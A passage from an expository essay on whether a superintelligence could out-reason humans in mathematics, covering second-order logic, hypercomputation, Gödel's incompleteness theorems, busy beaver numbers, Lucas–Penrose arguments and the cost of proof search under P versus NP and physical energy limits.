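No set of first-order axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on can rule out extra "numbers". Suppose we take all the first-order truths about the ordinary numbers, introduce a name k for some number, and add the premises "k is not 0", "k is not 1", "k is not 2" and so on without end. Any proof of a contradiction would be finite and use only finitely many of these premises, and we can make those true by choosing a large enough ordinary number as k. So there is no such proof, and by the completeness theorem, some structure makes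 all the premises true. In that structure, k is an extra "number" that comes after all the ordinary ones.

The second-order principle of induction rules out these extra elements. It says that if 0 has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then everything in the structure has it. Being one of the ordinary numbers is such a property, so the structure contains only ordinary numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) explains that a few second-order axioms completely determine the structure of the numbers.

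These axioms contradict the infinite list of premises about k, so in second-order logic the two together imply every statement, even 0 = 1. No system of finite proofs can capture this valid inference, because each proof uses only finitely many of the premises, and any finite part of the list is consistent with the axioms.

The problem also arises with finitely many premises, which is all a person could write down. Because the second-order axioms fix the structure of the numbers, either a given statement of arithmetic or its negation follows from them. If a program could list all valid second-order sentences, we could settle any question of arithmetic by waiting until the program printed either "if the axioms are true, so is this statement" or "if the axioms are true, this statement is false". Whether a program stops is such a question once we encode the program as a number, so this method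 would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Therefore, no program can list the valid second-order sentences. Gödel's incompleteness theorems lead to the same result.

So the first half of premise 2 is false if second-order consequences count as valid inferences, which is disputed. The encyclopedia entry describes one second-order sentence that is true in some structure exactly if the continuum hypothesis is true, and another that is true in some structure exactly if the hypothesis is false. A mind that could recognize every valid second-order sentence would therefore know whether the hypothesis is true. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing" because he thought its supposed facts about logic were really facts about sets. On his view, such a mind's only advantage over us would still be its axioms.

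In practice, people use second-order logic with effective rules. In 1950 Leon Henkin showed that these rules are complete if "all properties" may refer to a limited stock of properties rather than to every possible one. *Second-Order Logic*, a dialogue on LessWrong, makes the same point by noting that the standard rules allow exactly the same proofs as a first-order logic with two kinds of object, numbers and collections of numbers.

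The dialogue also describes a hypothetical species that cannot form the notion of "all properties". Its members could insist that they meant the ordinary numbers, but could not explain how those numbers differ from the structures with intruders. If the comparison with a two-sorted logic is right, they could still derive every theorem that we derive from second-order axioms. Our advantage over them would be in what we mean by our theorems, and so in our concepts.

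### What a stronger logic has to give up

A superior mind might instead use a logic that is stronger than first-order logic but still has effective rules. In 1969 Lindström proved that any such logic must contain a sentence that is true in some uncountable structure but in no countable one.

He used a very broad notion of a logic. It needs a collection of sentences, each of which is true or false in any given structure, and it must allow us to combine sentences with "and" and negate them with "not". Two structures with the same arrangement of objects must also make the same sentences true. Lindström asked what happens when such a logic can express everything that first-order logic can and shares two of its properties:

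- A program can list all the valid sentences.
- Any sentence that is true in some infinite structure is also true in one whose objects we could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Logicians call such a structure countable.

He proved that a logic with both properties can express only what first-order logic can. Another version of the theorem requires compactness instead of the list of valid sentences. A logic is compact if, whenever the premises in every finite part of a set can be true together, all the premises in the set can be true together. Second-order logic is not compact, as the premises about k show.

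If we add the phrase "there are infinitely many" to first-order logic, we can say that no number has infinitely many numbers below it. This excludes nonstandard numbers and leaves only the ordinary ones, but no program can then list all the valid sentences, for the same reason as in second-order logic. If we instead add "there are uncountably many", a program can still list all the valid sentences, but the sentence "there are uncountably many objects" is true only in uncountable structures.

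The second example shows that Lindström's theorem does not make first-order logic the strongest logic with effective rules. Väänänen and Westerståhl interpret the theorem to mean that any stronger logic must be able to express something about the sizes of infinite collections. For comparing human and advanced minds, it matters more whether a program can list the stronger logic's valid sentences. If one can, a person with paper can carry out the same program. If none can, an advanced mind gains nothing from that logic's extra inferences unless it can do something no Turing machine can.

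### Rules with infinitely many premises

One way to escape these limits is to allow infinitely long proofs. The best-known example is the ω-rule (omega rule) for arithmetic. If 0 has some property, 1 has it, 2 has it, and so on for each number, the rule lets us conclude that every number has it. As long as 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true.

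Adding the ω-rule to the usual axioms of arithmetic makes every arithmetical truth provable. Simple equations can be proved by calculation. A true statement that some number has a property follows from an example, and the ω-rule lets us prove a true statement about all numbers from its infinitely many instances. The same steps prove more complicated statements from simpler ones. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, each even number from 4 upwards has a short proof (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5), and one use of the ω-rule combines these into a proof of the conjecture.

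No human will ever finish checking infinitely many premises, and neither will a computer that takes some minimum time over each. People can often avoid checking each case by using a single argument that covers them all. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n because it equals n(n + 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even.

This suggests allowing the ω-rule only when a program can write out the proofs of all the instances. In 1959 Joseph Shoenfield proved that even this restricted rule yields every arithmetical truth. But before applying it we must know that the program produces a correct proof for every number, which is itself a claim about all numbers. For many truths, that claim will be as hard to establish as the statement we wanted to prove.

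### Machines that could finish an infinite search

A machine that could complete infinitely many steps would not need such shortcuts. According to *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (Syropoulos, 2008), Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot coined "hypercomputation" in 1999 for the work of machines that go beyond Turing's. One design, the accelerated Turing machine, takes one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the one after that, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two seconds. Suppose we set it to look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and to switch on a light if it finds one. If the light is off after two seconds, the conjecture is true.

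In his 2002 survey *Hypercomputation*, Ord argues that ordinary computation sets a fixed limit on the conclusions anyone can validly generate from given premises. With hypercomputation, he says, the number of valid inferences would grow with computing power, so what we can prove would depend on physics.

This is right about the conclusions a reasoner can obtain, but no machine changes what follows from the premises. In first-order logic, every consequence already has a finite proof, so a hypercomputer would find no additional ones, but it would find out what does not follow. That could be valuable. For example, learning that no contradiction follows from the axioms of set theory would show that they are consistent. More powerful designs in Ord's survey could list all the truths of arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorems do not rule this out, since they apply only to systems with effective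 rules.

In 1939 Turing described machines that can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no Turing machine can settle. Calculemus' *Alan Turing* reports that Turing applied his original argument to these machines, so they too leave some questions unsolved. Max Newman, who had introduced Turing to mathematical logic, compared the oracle to a mathematician having an idea. But the oracle is too powerful for this comparison, because no human can immediately answer every question that the oracle can.

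The Church–Turing thesis concerns only what a clerk can do without insight, so it does not exclude a physical hypercomputer. The main objections come from physics. The moving parts of an accelerated machine would soon have to travel faster than light. Shrinking the distances at each step would avoid this, but Ord notes that quantum mechanics appears to rule out measuring anything below about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Storing infinitely many digits in one quantity, such as the length of a rod, would require measurements of unlimited precision.

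General relativity may offer a way around the speed limit. Some solutions of its equations allow a computer to run forever while an observer on another path receives all its results within a finite time. Ord reports that Gábor Etesi and István Németi considered this physically plausible near a rotating, electrically charged black hole. But John Earman and John Norton had pointed out in 1993 that the signals in such spacetimes may reach the observer with unlimited energy, which would destroy any receiver. The computer would also need unlimited memory and fuel, and it must never break down.

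Quantum mechanics seems to provide sequences that no Turing machine can produce. Ord's example is a series of unstable particles, each observed for one half-life, during which it has an even chance of decaying. If the outcomes are truly random, the chance that any program would print the same endless sequence is zero. But such a sequence is useless for mathematics, since it does not answer any question we could specify in advance.

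Syropoulos is more optimistic. He points to a proposal by Tien Kieu to use a slowly changing quantum system to determine whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, which no Turing machine can do in general. Warren Smith published objections, which Kieu rejected. Syropoulos sides with Kieu, but concedes that it remains to be seen how to implement the individual steps efficiently. He is plainly mistaken, however, in arguing that Andrew Wiles computed something noncomputable by proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The undecidability results concern methods that answer infinitely many questions, and a blind search through proofs can find a single proof.

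Even if somebody built a hypercomputer, it would be hard to recognize. Suppose somebody claims that a box solves the halting problem. If the box answers that a program stops, we can confirm this by running the program until it does, but no amount of waiting will confirm an answer that a program never stops. Any finite number of correct answers could also come from an ordinary computer with those answers stored in its memory.

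Ord replies that we could trust the box if our best physical theory predicted that it would give the right answers, just as we rely on physics when we trust an ordinary computer. That is true, but we can also check an ordinary computer's work by hand or on a machine of a different design. Our evidence for the theory behind the box would be finitely many measurements of limited precision, while the box's answers would depend on the theory holding exactly through infinitely many steps.

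If a hypercomputer existed and its owner had good reason to trust it, the owner would have an advantage in kind over unaided humans. Somebody could tell us the answer to any one halting question, but no finite amount of extra time, memory and information would let us answer them all. Humans with access to the machine would share the advantage. However, no known physical system is a hypercomputer. Today's AI models run on ordinary digital hardware, and even a quantum computer, though faster at some tasks, can compute only what a Turing machine could compute with enough time and memory.

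## Truths that need new axioms

A person who accepted no axioms about infinite sets would miss large parts of mathematics, however well they reasoned. A superior mind might be ahead of humans in the same way, by knowing axioms that we don't. Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems make this a serious possibility because they imply that no list of axioms that a program can print will settle every question, even about whole numbers.

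### Gödel's two theorems

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) states Gödel's incompleteness theorems for any formal system that is consistent, contains a modest amount of arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list. Every such system has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor refute (the first theorem), and it cannot prove its own consistency (the second).

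To see why the first theorem holds, take such a system, S, and write a program, R, that goes through all of S's proofs one after another. R looks for proofs about R itself, which is possible because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text. It follows two rules:

- If it finds a proof that R never stops, it stops.
- If it finds a proof that R stops, it enters an endless loop.

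Suppose R first finds a proof that it never stops. R then stops, and S can prove that it does, because a little arithmetic is enough to describe a finite run step by step. S therefore proves both that R stops and that it doesn't. If R instead first finds a proof that it stops, it enters the loop, and S can prove that too, so S is again inconsistent. If S is consistent, neither proof exists. R therefore searches forever, and "R never stops" is a true statement that S cannot prove.

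bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a simpler machine that follows only the first rule. It also never stops, and the system also cannot prove this. But a consistent system might contain a false proof that the simpler machine stops. J. Barkley Rosser closed this gap in 1936 with the idea behind the second rule.

The second theorem follows from the first. We have just shown that if S is consistent, R never stops, and S contains enough arithmetic to prove this too. So if S could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that R never stops, which it can't.

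None of this conflicts with the completeness of the first-order rules, which guarantees proofs only of what follows from the given axioms. "R never stops" does not follow from S's axioms, so there is a structure in which the axioms are true and R stops. This structure has extra "numbers" after all the ordinary ones, and R "stops" in it after k steps, where k is an extra number. *Second-Order Logic* makes the same point about a machine that looks for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for 0, 1, 2 and so on. The real machine would run forever, but this can't be proved from the axioms because they are too weak to imply it, not because a rule of inference is missing.

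### Adding consistency again and again

Anyone who accepts the axioms of S has good reason to accept "S is consistent" as a further axiom. Adding it gives a stronger system, S₁, which cannot prove its own consistency either. Adding "S₁ is consistent" then gives S₂, and so on. *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (Turing, 1939) investigates how far this process leads.

Ordinals number the positions in a sequence that may continue after infinitely many steps. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω+ω, ω² and beyond. The system Sω combines the axioms of S, S₁, S₂ and the other finite stages. It still can't prove its own consistency, and adding the axiom that Sω is consistent gives Sω₊₁.

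Turing proved that for any true statement that every number passes some mechanical test, there is a way of carrying out the process, starting from Peano arithmetic, that proves the statement at stage ω+1. Goldbach's conjecture is such a statement, if it is true.

The catch is in the words "a way of carrying out the process". To express "Sω is consistent" in arithmetic, we have to refer to Sω through a program that lists its axioms, and many different programs list the same axioms. A simplified version of Turing's trick uses a program that tests one more even number, starting from 4, before printing each axiom. If the number is not the sum of two primes, the program prints "0 = 1" as an axiom.

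If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this program prints exactly the axioms of Sω. Suppose we add the statement that the program's axioms are consistent. The conjecture then has a very short proof, because a counterexample would make the program print "0 = 1", and its axioms would be inconsistent. But nobody has a reason to accept the added statement without first knowing that the program never prints "0 = 1", which is Goldbach's conjecture itself.

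Walsh points out that the proof does not really use the earlier consistency statements. Turing understood the problem and called his theorem "of no value", because anyone who proved Fermat's Last Theorem this way would be assuming it.

Turing also conjectured that longer sequences would reach every truth of arithmetic. This would include statements such as "for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes", which no mechanical test of each number can check. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that Turing's method falls short, but that a stronger one succeeds. At each stage, Feferman added the principle that if the system proves that a number has some arithmetical property, then the number has it. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024), this construction reaches every arithmetical truth by stage ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

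Pakhomov and colleagues found exact limits on the number of stages needed. A true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…" needs at most ω+1 stages. With five alternating uses of "for every" and "there is" instead of three, the limit is ω²+1, with seven it is ω³+1, and so on. They think such limits count against another of Turing's hopes, to measure a theorem's depth by the stage at which it becomes provable. A theorem can become provable early just because someone chose a convenient description of the axioms.

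Feferman's theorem has the same limitation as Turing's. Some single paths through the ordinals even lead to every arithmetical truth, but Walsh notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying all those truths. A mind that could identify the path could therefore identify the truths without it.

One could try to rule out the tricks by allowing only natural descriptions, but nobody has managed to define "natural" precisely. Even without tricks, we need to know that the ordering is an ordinal, which means that it contains no endless descent. Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent if there is no endless descent in an ordinal called ε₀. His other assumptions were very elementary, so nearly all the remaining doubt was about ε₀.

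### How mathematicians justify an axiom

Set theorists looking for stronger axioms ask whether a proposed axiom fits the concept of a set (intrinsic evidence) and whether it has good consequences (extrinsic evidence).

On the usual picture, sets form in stages, and each stage contains every set whose members come from earlier stages. The stages continue as far as possible. Some set theorists conclude that there should be an inaccessible cardinal, a size too large to reach from smaller sizes using the operations of standard set theory. All the standard axioms are true of the sets that form before the corresponding stage. The existence of an inaccessible cardinal therefore implies that standard set theory is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem, standard set theory cannot prove that there is one. Axioms asserting that such sizes exist are called large cardinal axioms, and many are much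 stronger than the axiom for inaccessible cardinals.

Intrinsic evidence can mislead even experts. Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* relied on the axiom that every property defines a collection. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction, because the collection of all collections that do not contain themselves would contain itself exactly if it didn't. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed a very strong large cardinal axiom, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that it contradicts the standard axioms.

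Gödel argued in 1947 that an axiom could also be accepted for its consequences, as a physical theory is. The best example concerns games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and a rule fixed in advance determines which infinite sequences win for the first player. In 1970 Donald Martin used a large cardinal axiom to prove that in a broad class of these games, one of the players has a winning strategy. Five years later he proved it for a large part of that class, the Borel games, from the standard axioms alone. For the Borel games, then, the large cardinal axiom had led to a correct result before anyone could prove it without that axiom.

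Walsh also discusses the philosopher Penelope Maddy's maxim that we should choose axioms that let a system interpret as many other systems as possible. Following it without restriction leads to contradictions, because logicians can construct artificial statements that add strength whether we accept or deny them. This doesn't seem to happen among the systems mathematicians actually use. Even systems based on conflicting ideas about sets can be ranked by strength, and the stronger ones prove all the arithmetic that the weaker ones do.

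If this pattern is general, an alien or artificial superintelligence that chose its own natural axioms would probably accept all the arithmetic that our axioms prove, and prove more. The evidence is limited, because "natural" has no definition and the pattern could be an accident of the few systems studied so far.

These methods may not be able to settle the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of real numbers is either the same size as the set of whole numbers or the same size as the set of all real numbers. Gödel in 1938 and Paul Cohen in 1963 showed that neither the hypothesis nor its negation adds strength to standard set theory, so Maddy's maxim gives no reason to prefer either. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 that the large cardinal axioms then under discussion do not settle the hypothesis, and their method gives the same result for the standard ones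 proposed since.

The set theorist W. Hugh Woodin argued around 2000 that the continuum hypothesis is false, but he later developed a programme that would make it true. Feferman doubted that the question was definite enough to have an answer. If he was right, a superintelligence would have no answer to discover. If there is an answer, a superintelligence might find much better evidence for it than Woodin did, but we know of no reason why people could not understand that evidence.

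### Chaitin's limit

In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin found a version of incompleteness that relates a system's size to what it can prove. The complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly does not. Because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

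Chaitin proved that a consistent system S can't prove that any particular string is much more complex than S itself. Suppose that a program for listing all of S's proofs takes up 100,000 bits. With few extra bits, we can make it search for a proof that some string can't be printed by any program of 200,000 bits or less, and print the first such string it finds. If S contained such a proof, this program of little more than 100,000 bits would print the string. S could also prove that the program prints it, so S would be inconsistent.

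The argument also applies to an AI system that never makes a false claim. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters is about 16 trillion bits in size, and without further input it couldn't correctly certify that any string is much more complex than that. This limit is higher than ours if we use only a page of axioms, but the advantage is not very impressive, since a person can toss a coin a million times and adopt the axiom that the resulting string has a complexity above 900,000 bits. The chance that this axiom is false is less than one in 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹.

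Coin tosses therefore give us as many new truths as we like, but these truths are nearly useless. Laurent Bienvenu and colleagues showed in 2014 that random axioms of this kind do not help with interesting questions, because any particular statement that has a good chance of becoming provable with them was already provable without them. The size of a system is therefore a poor measure of its strength. The axioms of set theory fit on a page but prove far more mathematics than Peano arithmetic with a million such random axioms added.

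### The busy beaver numbers

The record running times of small Turing machines, discussed earlier with the halting problem, make incompleteness more concrete. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced these records, called busy beaver numbers, in 1962. S(n) is the record for machines with n states, and its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

Quanta Magazine (2025) describes how to search for the next Busy Beaver number. One lists all machines of the given size, runs them, discards those that clearly never stop, and records how long the others take. The hard cases are machines that keep running without any obvious pattern. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops. They wrote the proof for the proof checker Coq. S(5) was the first new value in over 40 years. In July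 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the proof into Lean, except for the cases of two machines, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that both of those followed within eleven days.

The behaviour of a six-state machine can depend on a hard question about numbers. Contributors to the same project found one such machine in 2024 and named it Antihydra. It in effect starts with 8 and keeps adding half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops if there have ever been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and if they do, the machine will almost certainly never stop, but nobody knew how to prove that when it was found. A proof may need only a new idea, not a new axiom.

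The standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, cannot settle the behavior of some larger machines. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit example, which has 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states in the same month, and by August 2025 Andrew Wade had a machine with 432. In October 2026 four people reduced the number to 215 in quick succession, two of them with help from ChatGPT. Vladimir Reshetnikov, who built the 215-state machine, used Claude to formalize the result.

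Such a machine lists all proofs from the standard axioms and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but they cannot prove this, because that would prove their own consistency. So they can't prove the value of S(215) either. If they proved that S(215) equals some number m, they could also prove that the machine has not stopped after m steps, and therefore that it never will.

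S(215) still has a true value. In *Busy Beaver Updates*, Aaronson stresses that every busy beaver number is well defined. He adds that the standard axioms prove every true statement of the form "this number is at least k", because running a suitable machine for k steps is enough to prove it. But some machines run forever without the axioms being able to prove it. Aaronson has conjectured that the standard axioms cannot determine even S(20), and that Peano arithmetic cannot determine even S(10).

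Stronger axioms have unprovable truths of their own. If there is an inaccessible cardinal, the standard axioms are consistent, so the 215-state machine never stops. Knowing this about one machine does not give us S(215). In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine for a much stronger system, one with large cardinals called subtle cardinals. If that system is consistent, the machine never stops, but the system cannot prove it.

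### Do humans surpass every machine?

Some philosophers have used Gödel's theorems to argue that people have an advantage over machines. In 1961 J. R. Lucas imagined a machine that can prove exactly the same arithmetical statements as a human mathematician. He argued that the mathematician can construct a statement like "R never stops" for this machine and see that it is true, although the machine cannot prove it. So the machine does not match her, and the same argument applies to every other machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in several books from 1989 onwards. According to Calculemus, he concluded that something in the brain must be physically uncomputable.

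The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960 to an earlier form of the argument, is that the mathematician has proved only that if the machine's system is consistent, then R never stops. The machine can prove this too. To conclude that R never stops, she would have to know that a system containing all her own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Frege's experience suggests that even a very careful logician can be wrong about whether a system is consistent.

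Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes and that the argument is about what they can establish in principle. This may be so, but it doesn't follow that they could in principle establish the consistency of everything they accept. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that an idealized reasoner can, without contradiction, know that it is some machine, as long as it doesn't know which.

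C. H. Whiteley gave a simple parallel in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this hardly makes them better thinkers than Lucas.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a related result about AI systems. Suppose a system, A, judges whether programs always stop, may answer "don't know", and never makes a false claim. As in the halting-problem argument, we write a program that does the opposite of what A predicts about it and stops if A answers "don't know". Either prediction would be false, so A must answer "don't know". The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove it.

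Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and able to solve every problem for which a human has a proof. The human's proof relies on an additional premise, that the system never makes a false claim, and fails if that premise is wrong. One could also write a program that asks a human expert to predict its output and then does the opposite, so the result doesn't show whether humans or AI systems reason better.

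In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion, which philosophers call Gödel's disjunction. Either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or no human proof could ever settle certain problems about the whole-number solutions of equations. If a machine could list exactly the truths of arithmetic that humans can ever prove, then by the first incompleteness theorem there would be a problem that neither the machine nor humans could solve. Gödel believed that the human mind surpasses every machine, but he did not claim to have proved it.

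### Could a superintelligence know more axioms?

If Gödel's belief was right, a superintelligence running on an ordinary computer could not prove everything that idealized humans can. If he was wrong, there are truths of arithmetic that humans can never prove, and another mind might have an axiom that implies some of them. But it would also need a reason to believe that axiom. A machine that just has a true axiom in its program is right by luck, since an otherwise identical machine with a false axiom would be equally confident.

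A machine could collect extrinsic evidence for new axioms much faster than set theorists do, perhaps working out in a day consequences that took them decades, and people could then read the results. It might also recommend axioms without being able to give an argument we understood. If humans later proved a thousand of its claims and refuted none, that would be some evidence for its other claims. But the proved claims would all follow from axioms humans already accepted, and the machine might be less reliable about claims that don't.

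Mathematicians, as a community, can work outside any single formal system. They propose axioms, find contradictions and change their minds, as they did after the discovery of Russell's paradox. A machine can do this too. Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and Gödel's theorems do not rule out a fallible machine that tries new axioms.

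Once a machine outputs an axiom, people can use it in proofs too. To have an advantage in kind over people across all of arithmetic, a superintelligence would need an endless supply of true axioms that no program could list. A computer without outside input cannot produce such a supply, because its own program would be listing the axioms. If the axioms came from a physical source, people could consult that source too.

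## The cost of searching for a proof

The third step of the argument from uniform logic relies on a procedure that writes out every string of symbols and tests whether each one is a proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10⁸⁵ strings of length 50, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Many proofs in a beginner's logic textbook are longer than 50 symbols. The procedure would eventually find them all, but it would have to go through too many strings for anyone to use it.

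### Checking and finding

In March 1956, Gödel wrote to John von Neumann and asked how many steps a machine needs, in the worst case, to find out whether a given formula has a proof of length n. If the number grew only like n or n², Gödel wrote, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. They could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. For n = 1,000, n² is a million, while the blind procedure goes through about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings.

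Gödel's question is now part of the P versus NP problem. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a machine can check that quickly. Gödel's problem is in NP because the proof is the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P.

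The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. We get a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three statements or their negations, and have to find out whether they can all be true together. If somebody proposes truth values for 300 statements, we can check them by reading through the list once, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed how to translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT without making it enormously longer. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore also let us build Gödel's machine.

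Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking one. A proof that they differ would have to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Allender and Williams (2026), in *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”*, reject one published attempt because it makes an unjustified assumption about all such algorithms.

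In a 2011 essay on why philosophers should care about complexity, Aaronson argued that the gap between polynomial and exponential growth matters for what it means to know something. The largest known prime at the time was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Everyone knew that there were larger ones, and "the first prime after that one" describes a particular number, but nobody would have said they knew it, because they had no fast way of producing its digits. Some formal theories of knowledge imply that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows all the theorems. Aaronson thought that a better theory has to account for how much work it takes to get from the axioms to the theorems.

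### What the Sun would pay for

Physics also limits search. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information, for example by resetting a memory cell to 0, must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, slightly above the temperature of the radiation that fills space, this is about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would yield about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, enough for about 6 × 10⁶⁹ (2²³²) erasures.

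If testing each candidate requires erasing one bit, a mind that used up the whole Sun could try every combination of 232 yes-or-no choices. Ten more choices would take 1,024 Suns, and all the ordinary matter in the observable universe would be enough for only about 308 choices. Speed does not help much either, because a mind that works a million times faster can handle only 20 more choices in the same time.

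The assumption of one erasure per candidate is debatable. A real test takes many steps, so ordinary hardware would use much more energy. But Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasures by recording its steps and later running them backwards. Such a machine would have no minimum energy use per candidate, although it would still need time to test each one.

A quantum computer could use Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm to search N candidates in about √N steps. At one erasure per step, the Sun's energy would then be enough for 464 choices instead of 232. Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if the candidates have no structure to exploit. A mind could also wait for the universe to cool. At a tenth of the temperature, the same energy allows ten times as many erasures, which adds about three choices.

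### Leaving out most of the candidates

Because extra speed and energy achieve so little, a mind that is good at search has to avoid looking at most of the candidates. One way is to use the structure of the problem. Suppose each clue in a puzzle specifies whether an odd or an even number of three statements are true. With 1,000 statements and about as many clues, the truth table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. But we can use a clue to express one statement in terms of the other two, then substitute that into the remaining clues to remove the statement from the puzzle, just as schoolchildren solve pairs of equations. This method takes about a billion small operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Nobody knows a comparable method for the "or" clauses of 3-SAT.

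Another way to shorten the search is to learn which steps look promising. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and there are 30 possible moves at each one. This gives about 3.5 × 10²⁹ sequences, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need 11 trillion years. If experience narrows the choice to three moves each time, only 3.5 billion sequences remain, and the machine finishes in under four seconds. But it may miss the proof. If the right move is among the three 95% of the time, the chance of keeping all 20 right moves is only about 36%.

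A good lemma, or intermediate result, also saves work. If somebody guesses which statement to prove at the halfway point, the 20-step search becomes two 10-step searches, which together have only about 10¹⁵ sequences even with all 30 moves allowed at each step. Mathematicians can also prove a lemma once and reuse it many times. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that removing all the lemmas from a first-order proof can make it longer by far more than an exponential factor.

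If P and NP are different, no combination of such techniques will be fast on every 3-SAT formula. But a theorem that interests mathematicians may be much easier to prove than the worst case, and a superior mind might have much better judgement than ours about where to look for a proof.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple has just one colour. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825.

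The three researchers translated the question into 3-SAT, with a statement "this number is red" for each number. Every triple contributes two clauses, one requiring at least one of its numbers to be red and the other requiring at least one not to be. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the first 7,825 numbers. The researchers used symmetries and chose carefully which numbers to colour first, which reduced the problem to just under a trillion cases. A supercomputer finished these in two days on 800 processors.

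The proof filled 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. A person reading 25 characters a second without a break would need about 250,000 years to read it all. By comparison, the 17 million lines of Lean code for the Riemann Hypothesis would probably fit into about a gigabyte.

Nobody learns from the 200-terabyte proof why the colouring fails at 7,825 rather than at some other number. The proof goes through the cases one by one, and in each case some triple ends up with only one colour. The insight went into designing the search. When a few colours lead to a contradiction, the program can discard all the colourings that contain them. It could not have tried all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, since the Sun's energy would be enough to check only 2²³² candidates.

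The number of candidates is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Raye argues in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that scheduling, planning and simulation have exponentially growing search spaces, so even a superintelligence with the best possible computer would face computations lasting millions of years. If P and NP are different, this is plausible for the worst cases of some of these problems, but it does not follow for the cases people need to solve.

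### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists do not know exactly how hard the worst cases of 3-SAT are either. Until recently, the best general methods took about 1.307ⁿ steps for n statements, which is far fewer than 2ⁿ but still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c > 0. If it is true, better methods could lower the exponent, but not below cn.

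On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the hypothesis false, and Anthropic released a separate proof shortly afterwards. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the same running time for both algorithms, roughly 2 to the power of n·log log n/√(log n), with an unspecified constant in the exponent. The factor log log n/√(log n) approaches 0 as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 1.05 for a thousand statements, 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

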